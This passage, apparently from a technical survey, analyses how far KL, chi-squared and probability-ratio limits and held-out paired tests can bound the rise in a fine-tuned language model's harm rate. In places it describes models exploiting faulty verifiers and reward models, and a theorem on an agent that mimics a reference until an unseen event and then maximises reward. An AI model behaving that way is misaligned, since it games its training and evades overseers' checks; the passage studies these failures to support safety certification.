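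This seems to have happened to some extent when Entesari and Fazlyab used safer reference models, trained with another defence, Antibody. The Antibody version of Qwen-3.5-4B responded harmfully 20.4% of the time before chance-constrained fine-tuning on the three tasks, and between 34.7% and 37.8% of the time afterwards. For the Llama version, the rate rose from 42.6% to between 54.3% and 64.1%. They conclude that the likelihood of the safe answers does not fully capture the safety that Antibody adds. They had not readjusted the threshold for these reference models, so a tighter one might have limited the increase.

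The method therefore limits, up to sampling error, how much less likely a given set of safe answers becomes. It only encourages safe behaviour in the responses users would see, and it does not certify a bound on the harm difference. Entesari and Fazlyab propose applying the chance constraint to scores of the model's own responses, which would constrain something much closer to that difference. Training would then have to generate and score new responses as the model changed. Constraining individual prompts would also require several responses to each, because a single harmful response could be a rare accident or the model's usual behaviour.

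## What a KL penalty toward the reference model bounds

Most of the training methods above penalise KL divergence from the starting model. If that model is also the reference for harm, the penalty might be enough by itself to limit extra harm, because models that respond in nearly the same way should do nearly the same amount of harm. Whether it is enough depends on how much extra harm a given divergence allows.

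### From a divergence to a harm rate

Let cost be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Write $h_0$ for the reference model's harm rate and $h$ for the tuned model's, and average the KL divergence over the same prompts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

$$|h-h_0|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.1 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) limits the change in harm rate to 22.4 percentage points. This limit is somewhat useful if the reference model responds harmfully half the time, but if the reference model's harm rate is 0.1%, the limit still allows the tuned model a rate as high as 22.5%.

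In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) applies the inequality to rewards with a fixed range and notes that most learned reward models have no such range. If the tails of the scores under the reference model are no heavier than a normal distribution's, fine-tuning can raise the average score by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of those scores. The same argument applies to a cost model's scores. But if the tails are heavy enough, a small divergence may not limit the average score at all.

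For the harm rate there is a tighter bound. Sorting responses into groups can never increase the divergence between two models (the data-processing inequality), so one can sort them into harmful and harmless and get

$$\mathrm{kl}(h,h_0)=h\ln\frac{h}{h_0}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The table gives the largest $h$ that satisfies this.

| Reference harm rate | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat |
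|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 25.7% | 69% |

If the reference model's harm rate is 0.1%, a fine-tuned model with a divergence of only 0.1 nats can have a harm rate of up to about 3.7%. This is far below the 22.5% bound from Pinsker's inequality, but still 37 times the reference model's rate. No better bound follows from the reference model's harm rate and the divergence alone, because a model can reach this one. If the reference model has a harm rate of 0.1% on every prompt, a model that makes each harmful response about 37 times as likely, and scales down the probabilities of the rest to compensate, has a divergence of 0.1 nats.

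The divergence has to be tiny to guarantee a useful margin this way. If the reference model's rate is 3% and the margin is half a percentage point, the divergence can be at most $\mathrm{kl}(0.035,\,0.03)$, or about 0.0004 nats for a whole response. Over 200 tokens, that averages about two millionths of a nat per token. By comparison, drawing two responses and keeping the better one can produce a divergence of 0.19 nats.

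With a zero margin, only a divergence budget of zero guarantees that the fine-tuned model stays within it. For small changes, $\mathrm{kl}(h,h_0)$ is close to $(h-h_0)^2/2h_0(1-h_0)$, so a budget of $D$ permits a rise of about $\sqrt{2h_0(1-h_0)D}$. This is positive whenever the budget is positive and the reference model is sometimes harmful, so a positive budget limits a rise in harm but can't exclude one. The exception is a reference model that never responds harmfully, since any model at a finite divergence from it never does either, but no language model meets this condition because language models give every response some probability.

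A penalty also doesn't cap the divergence, so the developer has to estimate it. Developers usually sample responses from the tuned model on prompts where harm matters, then average the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each response. They could instead grade those responses for harm, which measures harm more directly.

### Chi-squared divergence

KL divergence is a weak limit on rare harms because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

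$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\rho-1)^2\big],\qquad \rho(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Let $H$ be 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The harm difference $h-h_0$ is the average of $(\rho-1)(H-h_0)$ over the reference model's responses, because $\rho-1$ averages zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|h-h_0|\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,h_0(1-h_0)} .$$

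*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves this bound for harmful responses that get past a safety filter. The factor $h_0(1-h_0)$ is the variance of harm under the reference model, and it makes the bound much tighter when harm is rare. With $\chi^2=0.1$ and a reference rate of 0.1%, the tuned model's rate can't exceed 1.1%. Without the variance factor, the bound would allow a rise of 31.6 percentage points.

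A chi-squared budget of 0.1 is much stricter than a KL budget of 0.1. The model that reached 3.7% with a KL divergence of 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of about 1.3. A developer can also train with a chi-squared penalty. Wachi and colleagues show that if training maximises average reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, with rewards clipped to a range of width $R$, the best policy has a chi-squared divergence of at most $R/\beta$. The developer knows this limit before training starts, but it holds only for the exact optimum.

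### Capping the probability ratio

If no response becomes more than $k$ times as likely as under the reference model, adding up the probabilities of all the harmful ones gives

$$h\le k\,h_0 .$$

With $k=2$, a harm rate of 0.1% can't rise above 0.2%. Only $k=1$ would rule out any rise, and it would make the two models identical. But if the cap holds by construction, testing the reference model can also bound the tuned model's harm rate. Suppose a developer tests the reference model on 3,000 random prompts and finds no harmful response. With 95% confidence, its harm rate is below 0.1%, so with $k=2$ the tuned model's harm rate is less than 0.1 percentage points higher, even if nobody has tested it.

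Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, apply this argument to control problems. They use trial runs to bound a safe policy's chance of violating a safety rule, then cap how many times more likely a new policy can make any action at each step. Over $T$ steps, a cap of $\alpha$ multiplies the bound by $\alpha^T$, which they warn makes it very conservative for long episodes. A language model takes one step per token. Over 200 tokens, a per-token cap of 1.01 allows a 7-fold rise in harm and a cap of 1.05 a 17,000-fold rise, so a useful cap has to cover the whole response. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce such a cap, though some sampling methods do.

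Best-of-n sampling is the simplest of them. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two responses have the same score, it returns $y$ with probability

$$F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores lower. These two chances differ by exactly $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. For numbers between 0 and 1, the $n$th powers differ by at most $n$ times as much as the numbers themselves. No response can therefore become more than $n$ times as likely.

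Best-of-16 shows how much the choice of limit matters. For best-of-$n$, Mroueh gives an upper bound of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence and $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ on the chi-squared divergence. If the reference model's harm rate is 0.1% and $n=16$, the three limits permit the following rates.

| What the developer knows | Value for n = 16 | Highest harm rate permitted |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | at most 1.84 nats | 36% |
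| Chi-squared divergence | at most 7.26 | 8.6% |
| Probability ratio | at most 16 | 1.6% |

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Overestimating the divergence is the more cautious error for a developer who wants to limit harm.

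The actual harm rate depends on which responses the reward model scores highest. On a single prompt, it is $h_0^n$ if every harmful response scores below every harmless one, and $1-(1-h_0)^n$ if every harmful response scores above every harmless one. In the second case, an $h_0$ of 1% becomes a harm rate of 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. Wachi and colleagues call this amplification and note that it can happen even when a safety filter's average error is very small.

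### The case for verifiable rewards

All of these bounds assume a worst-case reward. The strongest argument for relying on KL-regularised training is that some rewards are unrelated to harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right or a program passes its tests.

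The best policy for such a reward is the one derived earlier with no cost term, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by $w=e^{g/\beta}$. Here $g$ is the response's chance of success. If $s$ is its chance of being safe, the change in safety is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]} .$$

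If safety and success are independent under the reference model, their covariance is zero and training does not change safety, whatever the value of $\beta$. Without independence, Cho and colleagues use a worst-case bound of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which omits the variance.

Independence fails in the earlier example with three responses because harmful help has the highest reward. With $\lambda=0$ and $\beta=1$, the covariance between harm and the weight is 0.51 and the average weight is 2.33. By the formula, the harm rate therefore rises by 21.8 percentage points, from 10% to 31.8%.

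Cho and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the model chooses a path, or pattern of tokens, before writing the response, and that each path has a fixed chance of success and of safety. This restricts little, because one can always treat each complete response as its own path. The second assumption, that a path's chance of success is independent of its chance of safety, matters more, and it is plausible on any single prompt. Nearly every response to a maths problem is harmless, so safety hardly varies. A request for a weapon has no correct answer to check, so every response gets zero reward and the weights are all equal.

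But the training prompts include none of the second kind. The objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, so a model can reach the optimum whatever it does on harmful requests. The tuned model's behaviour on those requests depends on how training on other prompts changes the shared weights, as in the earlier experiments with harmless data. The covariance formula doesn't describe this effect.

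The penalty was also very weak in the models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, where they set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Taken at face value, these settings mean that one correct answer offsets 10,000 or 1,000 nats of divergence. The best policy is then practically the reference model restricted to correct answers. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, this policy's chi-squared divergence from it is $1/p-1$, so the worst-case bound $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ allows any change in safety when $p$ is 50% or less. The ratio cap is more useful, since no response becomes more than $1/p$ times as likely, but this again holds only on the training prompts.

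Verifiable rewards can also be related to harm. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies checkers that accept some wrong answers, so training rewards those answers too. It derives conditions under which the model exploits such errors more as training continues, and proves that the training record gives no advantage in detecting them. Rewards from users are even less likely to be independent of harm. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), researchers trained 11 instruction-following models on user feedback simulated by another model. Earlier safety training made harmful behaviour more likely in some environments and less likely in others, depending on their design.

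### What the paired experiments found

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. One automatic judge scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another classified it as harmful or not. Across six RLVR models, the average score changed by −0.019 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.006), and the share of responses classified as harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points (2.3 to 4.1). For two models that other researchers had trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the average score rose by 0.828 and the harmful share by 24.8 points.

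The results for the six models are split, which their average does not show. The table shows harm rates on BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts and is by far the largest of the datasets. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model before RLVR | Trained on | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | maths, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −10.0 |
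| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | maths, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | maths, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | maths, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% | +5.8 |

The harm rate rose in four of the six pairs. The average fell only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model that already responded harmfully to most of these prompts and had few safeguards to lose. Without its two pairs, the harm rate rose by an average of about 2.4 points across all five datasets. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise of 5.8 points is almost four times its standard error, and the other judge's average score also rose. A developer who used the starting point of that model as the reference would have to reject the trained model under any margin below several points.

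RLVR still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning. The two supervised models, trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model, reached harm rates of 27.5% and 50.3% on BeaverTails. But they also improved far more on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where their accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%. The RLVR model solved only one more problem than before, raising its accuracy to 16.7%, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harm RLVR would do if it improved accuracy as much.

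RLVR's milder effect may instead come from the model learning from its own responses. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, and that learning from its own responses keeps this divergence small. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that training on the model's own responses, rather than the KL penalty, explains most of the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. A model that nearly always refuses rarely produces a harmful answer for training to reinforce. If this explanation is right, a small divergence may well accompany preserved safeguards, but adding a KL penalty to another training method wouldn't necessarily preserve them.

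### References that only imitate a trusted policy

The bounds limit harm relative to the reference model, which may be less trustworthy than it looks. A pretrained language model only approximates the people whose writing it imitates, so it may do things that those people could be trusted never to do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL constraint towards such an imitator may not restrain a capable reinforcement learner.

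KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and both the imitator and the tuned model take it 1% of the time but otherwise match the people. The divergence from the tuned model to the imitator is zero. The divergence from the people to the imitator, which training the imitator reduces, is 0.01 nats. Yet the divergence from the tuned model to the people is infinite, because the tuned model sometimes takes an action they never take.

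If the requirement only compares the tuned model with its reference, this is mainly a reason to choose the reference carefully. Their main theorem is more troubling, because it concerns behaviour that is rare in the reference model and common in the tuned one. The theorem applies to an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ occurs and then switches to maximising a given reward. If $E$ has never happened, no amount of data can distinguish them. The imitator must therefore give the second hypothesis some weight, smaller than the first's only by a factor that depends on how much extra code the switch needs.

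A reinforcement learner can wait for $E$ and then adopt the switched behaviour. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then at most roughly the length of a program that recognises $E$, computes the reward and searches for a good plan. This bound doesn't grow with how long the learner then acts, and more training data raises it only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also show that total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL, because a learner constrained by it raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the reference is perfect.

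Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral base model wrote the student's. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The reference was also the Mixtral base model. They built the agent so that its total KL divergence from the reference over a 256-token episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

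With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the reference model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

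If the reference model gives a behaviour probability $q$, making it certain takes a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so 10 nats are enough for any behaviour with a probability above about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. They also found that silences were at least as frequent in longer episodes as in shorter ones with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could miss such a change.

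A silent teacher is not dangerous. The evidence also comes from only six agents, because Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. The experiment still shows that a seemingly small KL budget can permit a large, unwelcome change.

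Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people, and it gives the leftover probability to asking for help. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for a suitable setting, this reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. When that holds, any limit on a model's KL divergence from the reference also limits its KL divergence from the trusted people by the same amount. Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a real language model, and harm could still rise even if the divergence from the trusted people is limited.

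### When rewards have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows another way the KL penalty can fail, even with a perfect reference model. The paper splits the reward into true usefulness and an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, but are no more useful than it.

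The construction raises the probability of rewards above some high value $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference model, and take $c=10$ and $t=10{,}000$. The tuned model then gets a reward that high once in 1,000 responses, compared with once in a trillion for the reference model. The average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, and it shrinks further as $t$ grows. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large $t$ was.

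How well a KL divergence limits harm depends on how harm is measured. If the reference model's harm rate is 0.1%, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the fine-tuned model's rate to about 1.2%. The same divergence does not limit the average score from a cost model with a heavy tail, because one response in a thousand can raise that average by any amount if it is harmful enough. This is a reason to prefer a bounded measure of harm, or to cap the scores, when relying on a divergence.

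Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A reward with a fixed range, such as a check that returns 0 or 1, cannot have heavy tails.

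Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty enough makes usefulness as high as one likes. A light tail alone doesn't guarantee this. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of usefulness but varies only among mediocre responses, so selecting for very high rewards selects mediocre responses with large positive errors. Since errors in real reward models probably depend on the quality of the response, they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason training on human feedback has worked.

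Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reply that the fault lies with KL divergence and that a stricter one repairs it. They use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\rho^\alpha\big],$$

which connects the three limits above. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, at $\alpha=2$ it is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For a large class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a limit on $D_\alpha$ also limits the rise in average reward. The class leaves out tails as heavy as $1/t^3$, but the Cauchy–Schwarz argument covers any reward with a finite variance. In the example with $c=10$, the chi-squared divergence is about a million, so even a generous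 limit on it would rule that policy out. Best-of-n sampling is safe from unlimited rises too, because its ratio cap keeps every $D_\alpha$ at or below $\ln n$.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of 6 to 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off. They saw a similar contrast with unaltered rewards, when a model learned to exploit a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. These experiments measured quality with a second reward model and didn't test for harm. A stricter divergence penalizes a model more for concentrating on rare responses, but like KL it doesn't measure harm.

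## Testing the trained model on held-out prompts

A developer can test directly for extra harm by running the finished model on prompts not used to train or select it, and grading the responses. This held-out test is the only step so far that can produce a certificate. Because the measured harm difference is an estimate, the developer calculates an upper limit that has at most a probability $\delta$ of falling below the true difference, and approves the model only if that limit is within the margin.

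### How HC-RLHF produces a certificate

Chittepu and colleagues built such a test into High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which they published before RAD. It follows the Seldonian approach and keeps a fixed cost limit $\tau$. They first split their prompts into a training set and a test set of $m$ prompts. On the training set they train a candidate with a reward model, a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier, much as in Safe RLHF. The candidate then answers each test prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and the upper limit is

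$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. For a large test set the quantile is about 1.28 when $\delta=0.1$ and 1.645 when $\delta=0.05$. If $U\le\tau$, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

A candidate that only just met the limit would usually fail, because $U$ is higher than the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues therefore train under a deliberately pessimistic constraint,

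$$\hat C+K(\delta)\,\hat s\le\tau,\qquad K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\hat C$ and $\hat s$ are estimates from recent training responses and $B$ is the batch size. The second term is twice the allowance that the test will make. The first is there because training checks the cost over and over on the same prompts, which makes the estimates too optimistic. They found the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. With $\delta=0.1$ and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ is about 0.97 if $B$ is the 32 responses that one of their four processors handles at a time, and about 0.5 if it is all 128. Training thus aims for an average cost between half a standard deviation and a full one below the limit, while the test itself asks for only 0.02 standard deviations.

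The guarantee doesn't depend on this pessimism, which only makes a pass more likely. Suppose the candidate's true average cost is above $\tau$. The test can approve the candidate only if $U$ is at most $\tau$, which means $U$ is below the true cost. If $U$ is a valid upper limit, this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The argument holds however the developer trained the candidate, as long as the test prompts had no influence on it.

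The theorem assumes that the average cost over the test prompts is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. It also assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the distribution of prompts users will send, and it defines harm by the cost model's scores. Either of the last two assumptions can fail in deployment.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts such high-probability guarantees with guarantees on expected risk, which hold only on average over repeated runs of the procedure. If a procedure returned a model one point over the limit in half its runs and one point under it in the other half, it would satisfy the expected-risk guarantee but violate the high-probability guarantee at any $\delta$ below 0.5.

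### A mistake in the printed algorithm

The test above compares $U$ with $\tau$, but the algorithm that Chittepu and colleagues printed compares it with zero. They define the quantity to bound as the average cost minus $\tau$, but the algorithm never subtracts $\tau$ from the scores, and the proof treats the raw scores as estimates of the difference. The two tests agree only when $\tau=0$. With $\tau=-9$, the printed test would approve a model with an average cost of −5 and $U=-4.8$, although its average cost is 4 points above $\tau$. Subtracting $\tau$ from every score fixes both the algorithm and the proof.

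A threshold of zero has a different problem here because the cost model's zero point is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues, unlike Dai and colleagues, trained their cost model on comparisons alone. Even a statistically valid certificate that the average cost is below zero is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing the fine-tuned model's average cost with the reference model's avoids this problem.

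### What the HC-RLHF experiments tested

In their main check of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. For each run, they resampled their data to draw a training set of 1,000. All 30 candidates passed the test, and all 30 were within the limit when checked on a large separate dataset.

With no failures in 30 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or about 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. However, the runs weren't fully independent, because resampled datasets overlap. Every candidate was also good, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one. The experiment is evidence that pessimistic training produces models within the harm limit, but checking the test itself would require running it on models slightly over that limit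 and counting how many it approved.

The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 reserved for the test. Chittepu and colleagues trained one model with each method at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. They acknowledge that one run per limit can't establish a failure rate, but the result is unsurprising because Safe RLHF steers towards the limit itself and can easily fail to meet it.

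They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' Llama models on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, and more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. A stricter limit on harm would not normally make a model more helpful, so some of the advantage may come from the different reinforcement learning algorithm they used for HC-RLHF.

### Running both models on the same prompts

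To turn this into a test against a reference model, the developer draws one response from each model to every test prompt and scores both in the same way. For prompt $i$, let

$$Z_i=c(x_i,y_i)-c(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the harm difference, and the developer approves the tuned model if

$$\bar Z+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s_Z}{\sqrt n}\le\varepsilon,$$

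where $n$ is the number of test prompts. The proof is the same as before, and Thomas and colleagues had already used a relative measure of this kind in their diabetes simulation.

A developer could instead measure the reference model once and use its average cost as $\tau$ in the original test. The upper limit would then leave out the error in that measurement, which the paired version includes.

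Pairing also makes the test more precise, because prompts that draw a harmful response from both models cancel out. From here on, let cost be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose each model responds harmfully to 10% of prompts, but their costs differ on only 3% of prompts. The variance of $Z_i$ is then 0.03. If the developer gave each model its own set of prompts, the variances of the two models' costs, 0.09 each, would add up to 0.18, and the test would need six times as many prompts for each model to be equally precise.

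### Three ways to calculate the upper limit

Student's t is one of several ways to calculate the limit. Suppose a developer tests 7,400 prompts, and only the tuned model is harmful on 111 of them and only the reference model on another 111. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% upper limit depends on the method.

| Method | Upper limit on the harm difference | What it assumes about the data |
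|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.33 points | The average is close to normally distributed |
| Exact binomial limits | 0.57 points | Each response is either harmful or not |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.8 points | Scores lie in a known range |

All three also assume independent prompts. With a margin of half a point, the model passes under Student's t, narrowly fails under the exact limits, and has no chance under Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

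$$\bar Z+W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $W$ is the width of the range. Here $W=2$, because differences run from −1 to 1. The formula takes no account of the fact that 97% of the differences are zero, so it allows for far more noise than there is.

The exact method in the table calculates an upper limit for the share of prompts on which only the tuned model is harmful and a lower limit for the share on which only the reference is. Each limit is allowed a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives a valid 95% limit on the difference between the shares. This limit is somewhat loose because it allows for both errors at once.

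When the margin is zero, McNemar's exact test is simpler. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one model is harmful. If the models are equally harmful, either one is equally likely to be the harmful one on each of these prompts. With 222 such prompts, the tuned model passes at the 5% level if it is the harmful one on 98 or fewer.

*TestPrism* (2026), a study of how to evaluate software tests, used this method to decide whether a revised strategy for Claude Opus 4.6 should replace the initial one. On 100 reserved tasks, the revised strategy succeeded on 12 where the initial one failed, and failed on 2 where the initial one succeeded. If the two strategies were equally good, a result at least that favourable would have a 0.65% chance of occurring, so the revised strategy passed.

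Student's t is the most convenient method, but its guarantee is only approximate. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) therefore calls algorithms "safe" when they use true confidence limits and only "semi-safe" when they use a t-test or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The approximation is good when the models differ on hundreds of prompts, but it fails when they differ on none, because $s_Z$ and the upper limit are then both zero, even if the developer tested only ten prompts.

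Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, ran into a similar problem in a comparison where differences were very rare. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a smaller one propose tokens for it to check. Kadadekar ran models with and without it on the same 953 prompts, about half of them testing safety and the rest general ability. In 25 of 27 comparisons, the results were equivalent within 3 points. The other two did not pass the equivalence test because both versions had perfect scores, which made the normal approximation break down.

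Kadadekar also applied McNemar's test to three pairs of models and found no significant differences, but there were too few disagreements for the test to detect one. The two versions in each pair disagreed on only two to four prompts, and even if all four disagreements had gone the same way, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.125. An exact confidence limit is more informative. With four disagreements in 953 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of disagreement is about 1%, and the change in harm can't be larger than that.

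### How many prompts the test needs

Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one model is harmful. If the true harm difference is $\Delta$, the number of prompts needed with Student's t is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,d}{(\varepsilon-\Delta)^2},$$

where $z$ denotes quantiles of the normal distribution and $1-\beta$ is the power, meaning the chance that an acceptable model passes. For $\delta=0.05$ and 80% power, the two quantiles are 1.645 and 0.842. If $d$ is 3%, the margin is half a point and the models are equally harmful, then

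$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times0.03}{0.005^2}\approx7{,}400 .$$

Halving the margin to a quarter of a point quadruples the number of prompts required to about 30,000, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires about 185,000. Hoeffding's inequality would require far more, about 720,000 for the half-point margin, according to a formula in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026). With Student's t, the 4,000 test prompts in HC-RLHF would be enough for a margin of about 0.7 points.

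The next table gives the chance that a tuned model passes a test of 7,400 prompts, again with $d$ at 3%.

| True harm difference | Zero margin | Half-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points worse | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.25 points worse | 0.2% | 34% |
| Equal | 5% | 80% |
| 0.25 points better | 34% | 98% |
| 0.5 points better | 80% | over 99.9% |

With a zero margin, a model exactly as harmful as its reference passes only 5% of the time, however many prompts are used. With more prompts, a smaller improvement is enough to pass reliably, but some improvement is always needed. A developer who insists on a zero margin should therefore train the model to be less harmful than its reference, just as HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint trains a model to be less harmful than a fixed limit requires.

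The developer has to guess $d$ before the test, for example from a trial on development prompts. $d$ isn't zero even when the two models are the same, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Drawing several responses to each prompt and averaging their costs removes some of that noise. But responses to the same prompt are not independent observations, so they can't replace new prompts.

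Tests with little data will often reject good models. Zhang and colleagues tried their version of the paired test on classifiers of handwritten digits. The test kept the existing model in every run, including one where the updated models were more accurate on average, because there was too little test data to certify any of them.

### Requiring a pass in every category

A single average can hide a rise in one kind of harm, so a developer may want a separate limit for each category, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 512 test examples per category. Their bad model was worse than the existing model by 0.022 in one category, just over the tolerance of 0.02, and better by 0.08 in all the others. The table shows how often each rule approved the bad model.

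| Rule for approval | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured decline is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No significant decline beyond the tolerance | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
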